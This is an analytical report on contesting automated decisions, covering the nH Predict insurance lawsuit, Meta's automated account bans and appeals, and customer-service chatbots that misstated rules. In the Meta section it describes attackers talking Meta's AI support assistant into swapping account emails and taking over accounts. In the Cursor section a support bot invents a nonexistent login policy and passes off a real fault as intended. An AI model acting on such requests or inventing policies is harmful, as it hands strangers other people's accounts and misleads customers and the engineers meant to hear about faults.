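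Both accounts could be partly true. A doctor may sign every denial while the prediction influences which cases reach the doctor, and when. Coordinators cannot deny care, so a coordinator under pressure to shorten stays would have to refer more patients to the medical director, or refer them sooner. In Baum and Laux's terms, the medical director is a gate, but the alleged pressure falls on the coordinators, who decide which patients to refer.

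Staff described the alleged 1 per cent target to STAT, a health news outlet. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1 per cent is about four hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. A coordinator could let one patient stay an extra week if others left early, so no single patient's file would show the pressure to meet the target.

Some evidence suggests that doctors have also used the prediction in their reasoning. STAT's reporters, Ross and Herman, obtained the records of a patient named Walter, whose insurer, Security Health Plan, had also hired naviHealth. The tool had predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate when asserting that Walter had recovered too much to meet Medicare's criteria. This is one case at another insurer, and the doctor might have reached the same conclusion without the estimate,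 but it is hard to reconcile with a strict separation between the prediction and the decision.

In the *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the plaintiffs also argue that their stories are too similar to be a coincidence, since UnitedHealth stopped paying for most of them after 8 to 19 days. This is weak evidence, because lawyers chose these plaintiffs and Medicare requires a first assessment by the eighth day. Comparing each denial date with the patient's predicted date would be a better test, but patients can rarely do this. The plaintiffs say that staff refuse requests for nH Predict reports, calling them proprietary.

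naviHealth has given its customers and the press different emphases. Its spokesman said that the length-of-stay predictions "are estimates only", while its website promised insurers significant savings on unnecessary care, as KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reported. The two statements are compatible if better planning gets patients home sooner. But the promise does give an insurer a reason to want the estimates followed.

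### The 90 per cent error rate and the arithmetic of appeals

The best-known claim about nH Predict, that it is wrong 90 per cent of the time, still circulates. Potter (2026) wrote *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in response to a post that presented the figure as breaking news almost three years after the lawsuit began.

The claimed error rate of over 90 per cent comes from the complaint, which alleges "upon information and belief" that appeals reverse over 90 per cent of denials. Lawyers use that phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove. The plaintiffs treat this overturn rate as the model's error rate. But nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need. Measuring its accuracy would mean comparing those estimates with the time patients turned out to need, and there are no public figures on that.

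An overturn rate does not give the error rate of the denials either. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of them, and reviewers reverse 80. The overturn rate is 80 per cent. If the reviewers are right, 80 of the appealed denials were wrong and 20 were correct, but nobody has reviewed the other 900.

Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the overturn rate, and *u* the unknown share of unappealed denials that are wrong. The share of all denials that are wrong is then

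*ar* + (1 − *a*)*u* = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9*u* = 0.08 + 0.9*u*.

The insurer's error rate could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 98 per cent, if every one was mistaken. The 80 per cent figure holds for all 1,000 only if the people who appealed had cases like everyone else's, which is unlikely because they chose to appeal. A patient with a strong case and a supportive doctor has more reason to appeal, which would make the unappealed denials more accurate than the appealed ones. But some patients are too ill or confused to appeal, or have no one to help them, and they may need the care most. The overturn rate cannot show which effect is larger.

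The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, which further weakens their inference from the overturn rate. The figure comes from a study of a different market, the Affordable Care Act marketplace plans typically bought by people under 65. If it applied here, patients would appeal two of every 1,000 denials, and a 90 per cent overturn rate would confirm fewer than two errors. A very low appeal rate supports the plaintiffs' complaint that wrongful denials go uncorrected, but it also leaves them with very little evidence of how many there are.

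In 2024, patients and their doctors appealed only a small portion of Medicare Advantage denials of prior authorization (approval before care begins). Insurers or reviewers overturned 80 per cent of the appealed denials at least in part, according to *The AIgorithm That Said No* (Dinerstein, 2026). These figures cover all kinds of care and all insurers, whether or not they used an algorithm.

The inspector general of the US health department provides some evidence about the other 900. The inspector general looked at denials generally and found that 13 per cent of denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them. Dinerstein sets this beside an 80 per cent "error rate" for the algorithm, but that rate covers only denials that were appealed, while the 13 per cent covers denials whether or not they were appealed. If 13 per cent of the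 1,000 denials in the example were wrong, there would be 130 errors, of which appeals would have corrected 80. The other 50 patients would never have appealed, and would have gone without care they were entitled to or paid for it themselves.

The plaintiffs' appeals don't fit a 90 per cent overturn rate well. Independent reviewers reversed one of Kell's denials and upheld the next, and they repeatedly rejected appeals by two other patients, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry. Clemens had a brain haemorrhage a week after going home, and Perry fell the day after he went home. These few cases don't show whether the reviewers applied Medicare's criteria correctly to patients who were nonetheless at risk or made the same mistake as the insurer.

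As in Robodebt, a successful appeal does not change the system, because the reviewers cannot tell UnitedHealth to change how it uses nH Predict. The plaintiffs also allege that the company tells staff to issue a new denial straight after a patient wins, so that the patient must start again. UnitedHealth could reply that patients' needs change as they recover, and in Kell's case the reviewer did reach a different conclusion within two weeks. But a patient who has to win repeatedly can lose coverage by missing one deadline or becoming too exhausted to appeal again.

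### What happened to coverage and to patients

In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the denial rate for post-acute care at UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. Denials for skilled nursing facilities rose faster after naviHealth took over. The staff also found that a company committee had approved an automated authorisation model after learning that it made reviews faster and increased denials.

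These findings concern prior authorization, a stage at which UnitedHealth says its medical directors never relied on nH Predict. The company was also introducing other automation at the time. The increase is therefore strong evidence that UnitedHealth's practice changed, but weaker evidence that nH Predict was the cause.

The one peer-reviewed study of nH Predict's effects, which Dinerstein summarises, found that it reduced coverage of post-acute care by 13 per cent. Patients were about as likely as before to go to a nursing facility but stayed for less time. The share of stays lasting more than 30 days fell by 7.1 percentage points, or 56 per cent, which implies a fall from roughly 13 per cent to under 6 per cent. The reductions were larger in for-profit facilities, which have more to gain from keeping patients longer. The study found no increase in deaths or hospital readmissions, and concluded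 that using an algorithm this way can cut relatively low-value care.

Neither side's account fully explains this. If most of the lost days had been vital, more patients would probably have died or returned to hospital. But if nH Predict merely gave families an estimate to plan around, the large fall in coverage is surprising, unless the planning itself got people home sooner. Deaths and readmissions are also crude measures that don't show whether a patient can climb the stairs to his flat, which Perry says he could not, or what a family pays for the remaining weeks of care. Gene Lokken, the 91-year-old after whom the case is named, stayed in his nursing facility for another year, which cost his family $12,000 to $14,000 a month.

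An average also cannot show whether an insurer treated a particular patient lawfully. Medicare coverage depends on whether that patient needs daily skilled care, so a policy that removes mostly low-value days can still deny some people care they are entitled to.

Medicare Advantage may reduce post-acute care without worse results for patients, even where nH Predict plays no part. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a study of nearly 7.3 million hospitalisations from 2015 and 2021. Medicare Advantage patients received less post-acute care than similar patients in traditional Medicare, but they did not die or return to hospital more often. However, the study excluded people who had spent more than 30 days in hospital, and sicker patients may need more care afterwards.

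### The lawsuit since 2023

The first plaintiffs sued in November 2023, seeking to represent everyone in UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans who had lost benefits because of nH Predict. On 13 February 2025 Judge Tunheim dismissed most of their claims. The federal Medicare Act overrides other law on how these plans decide coverage, so the court could not consider whether the patients should have received more care or whether the clinical judgments were reasonable.

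Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care. In June 2025 the judge confirmed that the case was limited to breaches of those documents. A trial would therefore decide whether doctors made the denials, but not whether the denials were medically sound.

UnitedHealth then asked to begin with evidence on whether it had used the tool in place of physicians, leaving wider questions for later. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025. On 9 March 2026, in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), she largely sided with the plaintiffs over which documents the company must hand over. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, these include:

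- all documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict, and policies on post-acute claims going back to January 2017
- projected savings on post-acute care from the purchase of naviHealth
- performance reviews and pay data for coordinators and medical directors
- records of the company's internal AI review board, including its members' names
- the names and contact details of staff involved in denying care to 300 patients.

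The court rejected UnitedHealth's argument that nothing from before July 2019 was relevant because the company had not yet begun using the tool. It cited the Senate figures and reasoned that older records would provide a baseline for how policies, incentives and evaluations had changed. The performance reviews could show whether the 1 per cent target existed and what happened to people who missed it. The public may not find out soon, because the documents go to the plaintiffs' lawyers and not into the open record.

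The plaintiffs say that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the promised human review. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) objects that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier and that the company had known of the overpayment theory since 2023. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let the case proceed as a class action. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) lists an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027, more than four years after the case began.

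### Rules that require a clinician to decide

Federal rules require a physician or another suitable clinician to review a Medicare Advantage denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. Since January 2024, a CMS rule has required insurers to base decisions on the patient's individual circumstances, not on an algorithm alone. It also requires them to publish the evidence behind any internal coverage criteria that their tools use. The advocacy group Public Citizen points out that the rule does not ban the tools.

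Some states have made similar rules for the insurers they regulate. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act requires that a licensed clinician make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Such laws may do little for the patients in the Minnesota case, because the Medicare Act overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, as it did most of the plaintiffs' claims.

The process UnitedHealth describes would satisfy a rule that a clinician must decide. But such a rule would barely address the alleged performance targets, discipline, and scheduling of reviews around a predicted date. It also would not set how long the clinician who signs a denial must spend on the file. The alleged target applied to lengths of stay, which coordinators influence without denying care.

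The 2024 rule goes further because it requires a decision based on the patient's circumstances, and a doctor who simply adopted the prediction would not be making one. That is difficult to prove when the doctor has also written down a medical reason. *AI-Generated Denials*, a note in the Columbia Law Review, records a complaint by the Senate subcommittee's majority staff that CMS had not given specific enough guidance on keeping predictions separate from decisions about patients. The same difficulty arises under European data protection law, where the question is whether human involvement was meaningful. Researchers have run experiments on how readily reviewers defer to a machine.

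Regulators could look for signs of this pressure in the data. In November 2023, 32 Democratic members of the House of Representatives suggested comparing the tools' guidance with insurers' actual decisions. Close agreement would not prove pressure, because an accurate prediction would also match a doctor's independent judgment. Denials clustered around the predicted date would be more suspicious, especially if similar patients in traditional Medicare went home at more varied times. Regulators would also need pay and performance records, which the Minnesota plaintiffs obtained only through a court order.

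Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, would intervene before insurers start using such algorithms. *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026), The Regulatory Review's summary of her work, reports that the Food and Drug Administration must test hospitals' diagnostic and treatment algorithms before they reach the market, but insurers' coverage algorithms usually face no such check. Insurers and developers also claim trade secrecy, which keeps outside researchers from validating the tools. Testing would show how often nH Predict misjudges a recovery, but it would not stop a manager from holding staff to an accurate average when a patient is recovering more slowly.

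## Meta's account suspensions and the search for a human reviewer

UnitedHealth says a doctor decides every denial, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes no comparable claim about closing accounts. In the first half of 2025 it closed 108.7 million Facebook accounts in the European Union, 97 per cent of them automatically, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Most were probably fake, but users around the world say Meta has also closed the accounts of real people who had broken no rule and who could not find anyone at the company to look at their case.

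The users' complaint is about contestability. Controllability is not the main difficulty, because Meta runs its own enforcement system and can adjust or stop it at will.

### How Meta closes an account

Meta uses three kinds of software to detect violations. Rate limits restrict how quickly an account can post or take other actions, which hampers bots. Matching tools look for copies of images, videos, text and links that Meta has already judged to break its rules. AI classifiers estimate how likely it is that new material breaks a rule. Depending on the result, the software leaves the material alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it or passes it to a human reviewer. Reviewers first see the cases that look most severe, most likely to be violations or fastest to spread. Meta does not give the probability above which its software acts alone.

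Before switching on a new tool, Meta logs what it would have done and has people check the results. It then monitors how many users appeal and how often they win, and its engineers may investigate if the figures look abnormal. Neither department behind Robodebt had a routine like this. But the routine works only if appeals are decided correctly. If the person or system deciding an appeal repeats the original mistake, the user loses and the tool looks accurate.

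Users who break ordinary rules collect strikes, which expire after a year. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the first strike usually brings only a warning, and later ones bring restrictions and eventually a ban. For some violations, Meta disables the account after a single post. Meta's *Disabling accounts* gives child sexual exploitation content as an example.

Meta's published rules are hard to follow even for specialists. In 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, took its first case about an account ban. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board noted that one Meta page sets a 30-day restriction at five strikes and another at ten. Meta told the Board that it does not use temporary suspensions as a penalty on Instagram. It only stops offenders from broadcasting live, which accounts with 1,000 followers or fewer cannot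 do anyway. For many Instagram users, a permanent ban is therefore the first penalty with any practical effect.

In its *Account Integrity* policy, Meta promises to notify users each time it removes their content and, in most cases, to explain why. A suspended Facebook user usually has 180 days to appeal, according to Fox News. If the appeal fails, Meta permanently disables the account and accepts no further requests for review.

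Meta's EU figures for Facebook show how often these appeals succeed. The third row is what remains after subtracting the two categories that Meta lists separately.

| Reason for closure, January to June 2025 | Accounts closed | Closed automatically | Appeals | Restored after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account integrity | 106.3 million | 97% | 2.84 million | 556,764 |
| Fraud and deception | 320,008 | 83% | 118,244 | 42,888 |
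| All other rules | 2.1 million | 77% | 843,511 | 261,885 |
| **Total** | **108.7 million** | **97%** | **3.8 million** | **861,537** |

Overall, Meta restored fewer than one account for every 100 it closed. Most of the closures fall under account integrity, a category that probably consists largely of fake accounts. Under "all other rules", Meta restored about one account for every eight it closed, and about 31 per cent of appeals succeeded. These ratios are approximate, because some of the appeals concern accounts that Meta closed before January. They also aren't error rates, for the same reasons that nH Predict's overturn rate isn't one, and Meta points out that not every restoration corrects an error.

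### Mistaken bans in 2025 and 2026

On 4 June 2025 Meta suspended the Instagram account of a man in Aberdeen, whom the BBC calls David, saying he had broken its rules on child sexual exploitation. He appealed that day. Meta then permanently disabled his Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts, and he lost over ten years of messages, photos and posts. Meta made the same accusation against a children's intensive-care nurse in California on 2 July, according to a television report in the AI Incident Database.

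By August, more than 500 people had contacted the BBC about bans and tens of thousands were complaining worldwide, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Meta admitted a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one. It reversed some bans after journalists raised them with the company, according to The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*.

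The complaints continued in 2026. Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband, woke one night in March to find that Meta had marked their accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. The accounts had nearly a million followers in total. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not appeal again. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026) relays her story from a New York Times report. By July, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to have humans review appeals.

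In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta later admitted another fault, a bug that had more than doubled its false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025. The company also said that it wrongly removes less than 0.1 per cent of the content people produce on Facebook and Instagram.

That percentage offers little reassurance because Meta divides its mistakes by everything people post, not by what it removes. Users post hundreds of billions of items a quarter. If they posted 200 billion, Meta could wrongly remove up to 200 million and still be within its figure. The percentage also covers only content, not accounts, so it doesn't measure how many people Meta has wrongly banned.

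Nobody outside Meta knows that number. The people who write to the BBC or sign a petition are not a random sample, and some of them may have broken the rules. The Oversight Board wants platforms to publish how many accounts they close for a single severe violation, and under which rule. With those figures, outsiders could at least see whether bans for child exploitation jumped in the summer of 2025.

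### Who managed to reach a person

A suspended account can cost users their business. Hanson's husband compared it to someone shutting down a physical shop or office. For users Meta accuses of child exploitation, the damage to their reputation may be worse, and some feared that the police would come. The fear has some basis, since Meta's platforms sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases in the last quarter of 2025. Meta did not say how many of those reports were about users whose accounts it later restored.

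Some laws that give customers the right to reach a human don't cover free services, so banned users have mostly had to find their own ways to reach one. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on its case, largely from people who didn't understand their ban or thought it was wrong. Some said that Meta had refused their appeals within moments, and many believed that no human had been involved. They couldn't check this, but Meta's own figures confirm that decisions were fast, with a median time of 0.9 hours for complaints from Facebook and Instagram users about their own content and accounts.

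Meta Verified, a paid subscription, offers round-the-clock access to a support agent by email or chat. But some commenters opened new accounts just to subscribe and still got no meaningful help. Others said that Meta then closed the new account too, because it does not allow banned users to open another.

Some people got Meta to review their cases through publicity or by knowing someone at the company. The Board's case began with an Instagram user who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed the posts only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board said that anyone without such connections would have had no recourse.

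The Board cannot help individuals who have lost their accounts, because its charter does not let it hear their appeals, but it could take this case because Meta referred it. The Board agreed that Meta was right to ban the man who threatened the journalist, but criticised how the company handles bans in general. It argued that an appeal is not effective if the same automated process looks at the same information again. It called for users to be able to explain themselves in writing and for human review of borderline cases, especially where one violation is enough for a ban. It offered these as guiding principles, not formal recommendations. Meta welcomed the decision and promised an update, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

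### Meta's AI support assistant

Meta has responded to complaints about support with more automation. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), it announced a central support hub and said that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30 per cent in a year. It also said that the "relative success rate" of recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30 per cent. A relative rise of that size could be an increase from 10 to 13 per cent, or from 60 to 78 per cent.

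Meta launched an AI support assistant worldwide in March 2026 (Meta, 2026). The assistant could reset passwords and carry out other account maintenance, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Unlike the call-centre employee at the plasterer's bank, it had permission to act.

Attackers soon persuaded the assistant to replace the email address on other people's Instagram accounts with their own, which let them take the accounts over. The victims included the Obama White House account and the cosmetics chain Sephora. Meta blamed a bug and has fixed it, according to Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*. Roth (2026) reported in *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta's AI chatbot* that Meta put the number of accounts at 20,225 in a notice to the state of Maine. The New York Times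 put it at 34,000.

Fraudsters fool human support staff too, but every attacker can exploit a flaw in a single assistant at once. Like banned users, the victims then found no way to take the problem to a human. Several people told the Oversight Board that strangers had broken into their accounts and used them, and that Meta had then banned the owners.

The assistant has not ended complaints about bans either. In September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto said that Meta had permanently closed her accounts without warning and that she could talk only to AI chatbots about it. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* that she had lost 20 years of memories.

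### Why Meta automates, and what human review would take

Meta has good reasons to act quickly and automatically. Meta (2026) reported acting against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. Over the whole year, it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements and 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres. Delay can also harm people. The threatened journalist told the Oversight Board that the man's posts had led to a large amount of abuse against her and forced her to take security measures, and the Board found that Meta's slowness had exposed her to "intolerable risk".

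The company also argues that AI is better at the job. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts told the New York Times that Meta's new AI tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than its human staff and find 10 per cent more violations. He said older AI tools had closed all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If he is right, the new tools would make 87 mistakes where human staff would have made 100. That is a good argument for using AI to make the first decision, but the people affected by those 87 mistakes would still need someone to notice them, and a similar model reviewing the decision may well repeat the mistake.

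If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each case and worked 900 hours in six months, checking all 108.7 million EU closures on Facebook would take roughly 20,000 full-time reviewers. Checking the 3.8 million appeals would take about 700, and the 843,511 appeals in the "all other rules" group would take fewer than 160. More people, including scammers, would appeal if they expected a human to listen, so appeals would need more reviewers than these figures suggest. Still, the fact that humans can't review every closure is a weak reason to leave appeals to software.

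Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its two 2026 reports, according to Social Media Today (2026).

### Outside review under the EU's Digital Services Act

Users in the EU have rights that David, the nurse and Ault do not. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires a platform to give reasons when it restricts content or an account and to tell the user how to challenge the decision. Article 20 lets users complain to the platform itself, which must not decide complaints solely by automated means. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, though "supervise" leaves room for argument about how much a person must do in each case. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions users have challenged internally since the law took effect.

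A user who is still dissatisfied can go to court, which is often impractical, or to one of nine independent dispute bodies certified under Article 21. These bodies are free or nearly free for users, and the platforms cover the costs. Platforms must engage with them in good faith but do not have to follow their decisions.

The largest set of recent figures comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre issued 10,285 decisions and found against the platform in 88 per cent of them. But 7,378 of the decisions went to the user by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. The centre examined the content in only the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59 per cent of them. Many of these were complaints about harmful posts that a platform had left up.

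More than 5,000 eligible users asked the centre to review an account suspension, but it received the content and decided on the merits in fewer than 150 cases. It upheld most of those suspensions and overturned about 35 per cent. The sample is small and includes only cases where the platform found and shared the content, so the result may not hold for the other suspensions.

Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions. The centre says platforms sometimes claim they cannot locate the content, or send something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. In one case, TikTok did send the centre the post that had led it to suspend a Romanian user for hate speech. The centre found that the post did not break the rule, and TikTok followed its recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike.

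User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, reports a similar gap. Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work there, report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (2026) that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded cases, and in 72.1 per cent of those with a substantive legal review. Where the platform should have supplied the restricted content, User Rights decided 66 per cent of disputes on the basis of missing information, nearly always in the user's favour.

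Users who win a dispute with Meta often see no change. According to User Rights, people complaining about Meta's platforms got what they wanted less than 7 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent at TikTok. Meta's own figures for Facebook are higher. In the first half of 2025 it received 491 decisions from dispute bodies, 295 of them against it, and reported implementing the decision in 32 per cent of disputes. RTÉ reported that by the end of August 2025 Meta had carried out about half of the Appeals Centre's overturn decisions to which it had responded, around 100 cases.

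A default decision is not a finding that the user is innocent, so Meta could fairly object that restoring every such account would bring back some abusers. But it can avoid most defaults by supplying the content. Platforms, dispute bodies and regulators are negotiating standards for this during 2026.

Even full cooperation would leave out some of the people with the most at stake. Appeals Centre Europe does not take cases about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts. Hungary's dispute body has turned away people who lost their accounts after a hack, because it could not identify a separate decision by the platform for them to challenge.

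## Air Canada and Cursor: chatbots that misstated company rules

Meta's support assistant did harm because it could change the email address on an account, but a chatbot without such powers may still cost customers money if it misinforms them about the company's rules. This happened to an Air Canada passenger in 2022. In 2025, the support chatbot for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, told users about a login rule that did not exist. Each company admitted that its chatbot's answer was wrong, but the Air Canada passenger had to go to a tribunal to get any money back.

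### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that anyone who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, reproduces the answer. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out requests made after travel.

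Moffatt also phoned the airline that day. An employee said the reduced fare was about $380 each way (in Canadian dollars), but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether Moffatt could apply afterwards. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the reduction on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund, so reaching a human who recognised the error did not resolve Moffatt's case. The airline says it provided a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

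The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it made an untrue or misleading statement, that it did so negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement, and that this caused a loss. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that Moffatt had proved all five. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship, and it was negligent because it did not take reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page, but it could not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another.

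Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lawyers' summaries often attribute that claim to the airline itself. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

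He awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between the amount he calculated Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare with taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. He made two $10 errors in the calculation, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been $670.88.

### Later rulings

Moffatt's case is a weak precedent. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, notes that it is not a court decision, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal does not treat its own earlier decisions as binding. Air Canada relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but never produced the relevant part, so a better-prepared contractual defence remains untested. The case also reveals little about AI. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the technology, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the chatbot may have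 given scripted answers triggered by keywords, in which case the error could have been just an outdated script.

A higher court in Germany has since reached a similar result for a chatbot that did use AI. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, which offers cosmetic treatments and whose managing directors appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In answer to plain questions, its chatbot had said that both men were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments". Neither had trained as a specialist, and the last two specialist titles do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which brought the case and has published the judgment, did not have to find a patient who had lost money, because German unfair competition law allows such associations to seek an order against misleading commercial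 statements.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the company's own conduct. The court noted that after the complaint the company had switched the chatbot off at once, then had it reprogrammed with an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the word *Facharzt* (specialist) and a filter that removed the word from replies. The court reasoned that a company able to do this so easily had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for what it said. Aesthetify could also have made these changes before launch, since prospective patients were bound to ask about qualifications. The court rejected the argument that people know chatbots make mistakes, reasoning that the company would hardly have put one on its website if customers distrusted them.

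On this reasoning, an operator's ability to control its chatbot is a ground for holding it liable. The court did not decide what should happen when a user provokes a false answer with leading questions, and it allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

A Chinese court reached the opposite result in a case that looks similar. A general-purpose AI app invented a university campus, insisted that it existed and promised compensation if the answer was wrong. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the app promised ¥100,000 and that the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim in January 2026, in a judgment that is now final. The court held that AI cannot make a legally binding promise of its own and, according to Sixth Tone, that the developer had not authorised the system to express intentions on its behalf. Chinese courts also require proof that the provider was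 at fault, which an error alone does not establish. But the app was not there to explain the developer's own prices or rules, and an airline that uses a chatbot to explain its fares will find it harder to deny that the chatbot speaks for it.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable decision in the United States as of June 2026. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Jasper Wong writes in *Counsel* magazine that it is an open question in England whether a chatbot's provider owes users a duty of care over what the chatbot tells them.

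### Cursor's invented login rule

In April 2025 some Cursor users found that the editor logged them out when they switched devices. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that those who contacted support got an email from "Sam" describing the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes one such email's explanation that Cursor was meant to work with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

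Sam was an AI system and the policy did not exist. A user posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit, and some people reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, then wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy. He added that the company had recently changed the security of its login sessions and was investigating whether this had caused the problem, according to NDTV's *AI Gone Wild*. The cause was a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two processes finishes first. Anysphere fixed it, refunded the user and began labelling AI-written support emails, according to The Register, as quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

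The users who wrote to support were reporting a real fault, but the reply described it as intended. Anyone who believed the email had no reason to pursue it further, so the support channel could have kept engineers from learning about the fault when it should have alerted them. The correction came quickly, but only after customers had embarrassed the company in public.

Labelling AI replies addresses one problem in the Cursor case, where the human name on the email gave readers less reason to doubt it, but it does not make later replies more accurate. Moffatt knew that the answer about bereavement fares came from a chatbot, and the tribunal still found that relying on it was reasonable.

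### Why an instruction does not guarantee compliance

An operator might hope to prevent such errors by telling the model never to state a policy that is not in its documents. A language model writes its reply in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, it calculates how probable each possible continuation is, given all the text in front of it, including the operator's instructions, any company documents and the customer's messages. Software then picks one of the likely continuations, and the process repeats.

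The instruction therefore makes an invented policy less likely, but nothing in this process checks the finished sentence against the instruction and blocks it if they conflict. By contrast, an ordinary program that compares the date of travel with today's date gives the same result every time. Even if a model breaks a rule in only one conversation in 1,000, 20 customers a week get a wrong answer if it holds 20,000 conversations a week.

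The risk is probably highest when the documents contain no answer. Most support emails that a model has learned from give a reason for the problem, so when a customer asks why the editor keeps logging him out, the model is more likely to generate a plausible reason than a statement that the cause is unknown.

### Limits around the model

Most companies start by giving the model approved text. Software searches the company's policies for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Liang counts it among the safeguards that have helped Chinese providers defend themselves in court. It makes the model less likely to invent information, but the model can still do so. Aesthetify said that its chatbot had learned only from the company's own web pages and FAQs, and both sides agreed that these contained no false claim about the directors.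 The website had at some point advertised the specialist titles of other doctors at the company, so the model may have wrongly attributed those titles to the directors.

Approved texts also have to agree. Air Canada's chatbot and its bereavement page gave opposite answers. An airline can avoid this by storing each rule once and having both the page and the chatbot use that copy.

Rules that a company can state exactly belong in ordinary software. If a refund tool rejects any application dated after the flight, a customer cannot get a late refund by persuading the chatbot. This protects the airline's money but would not have helped Moffatt, whose loss came from the chatbot's false statement rather than from any action it took.

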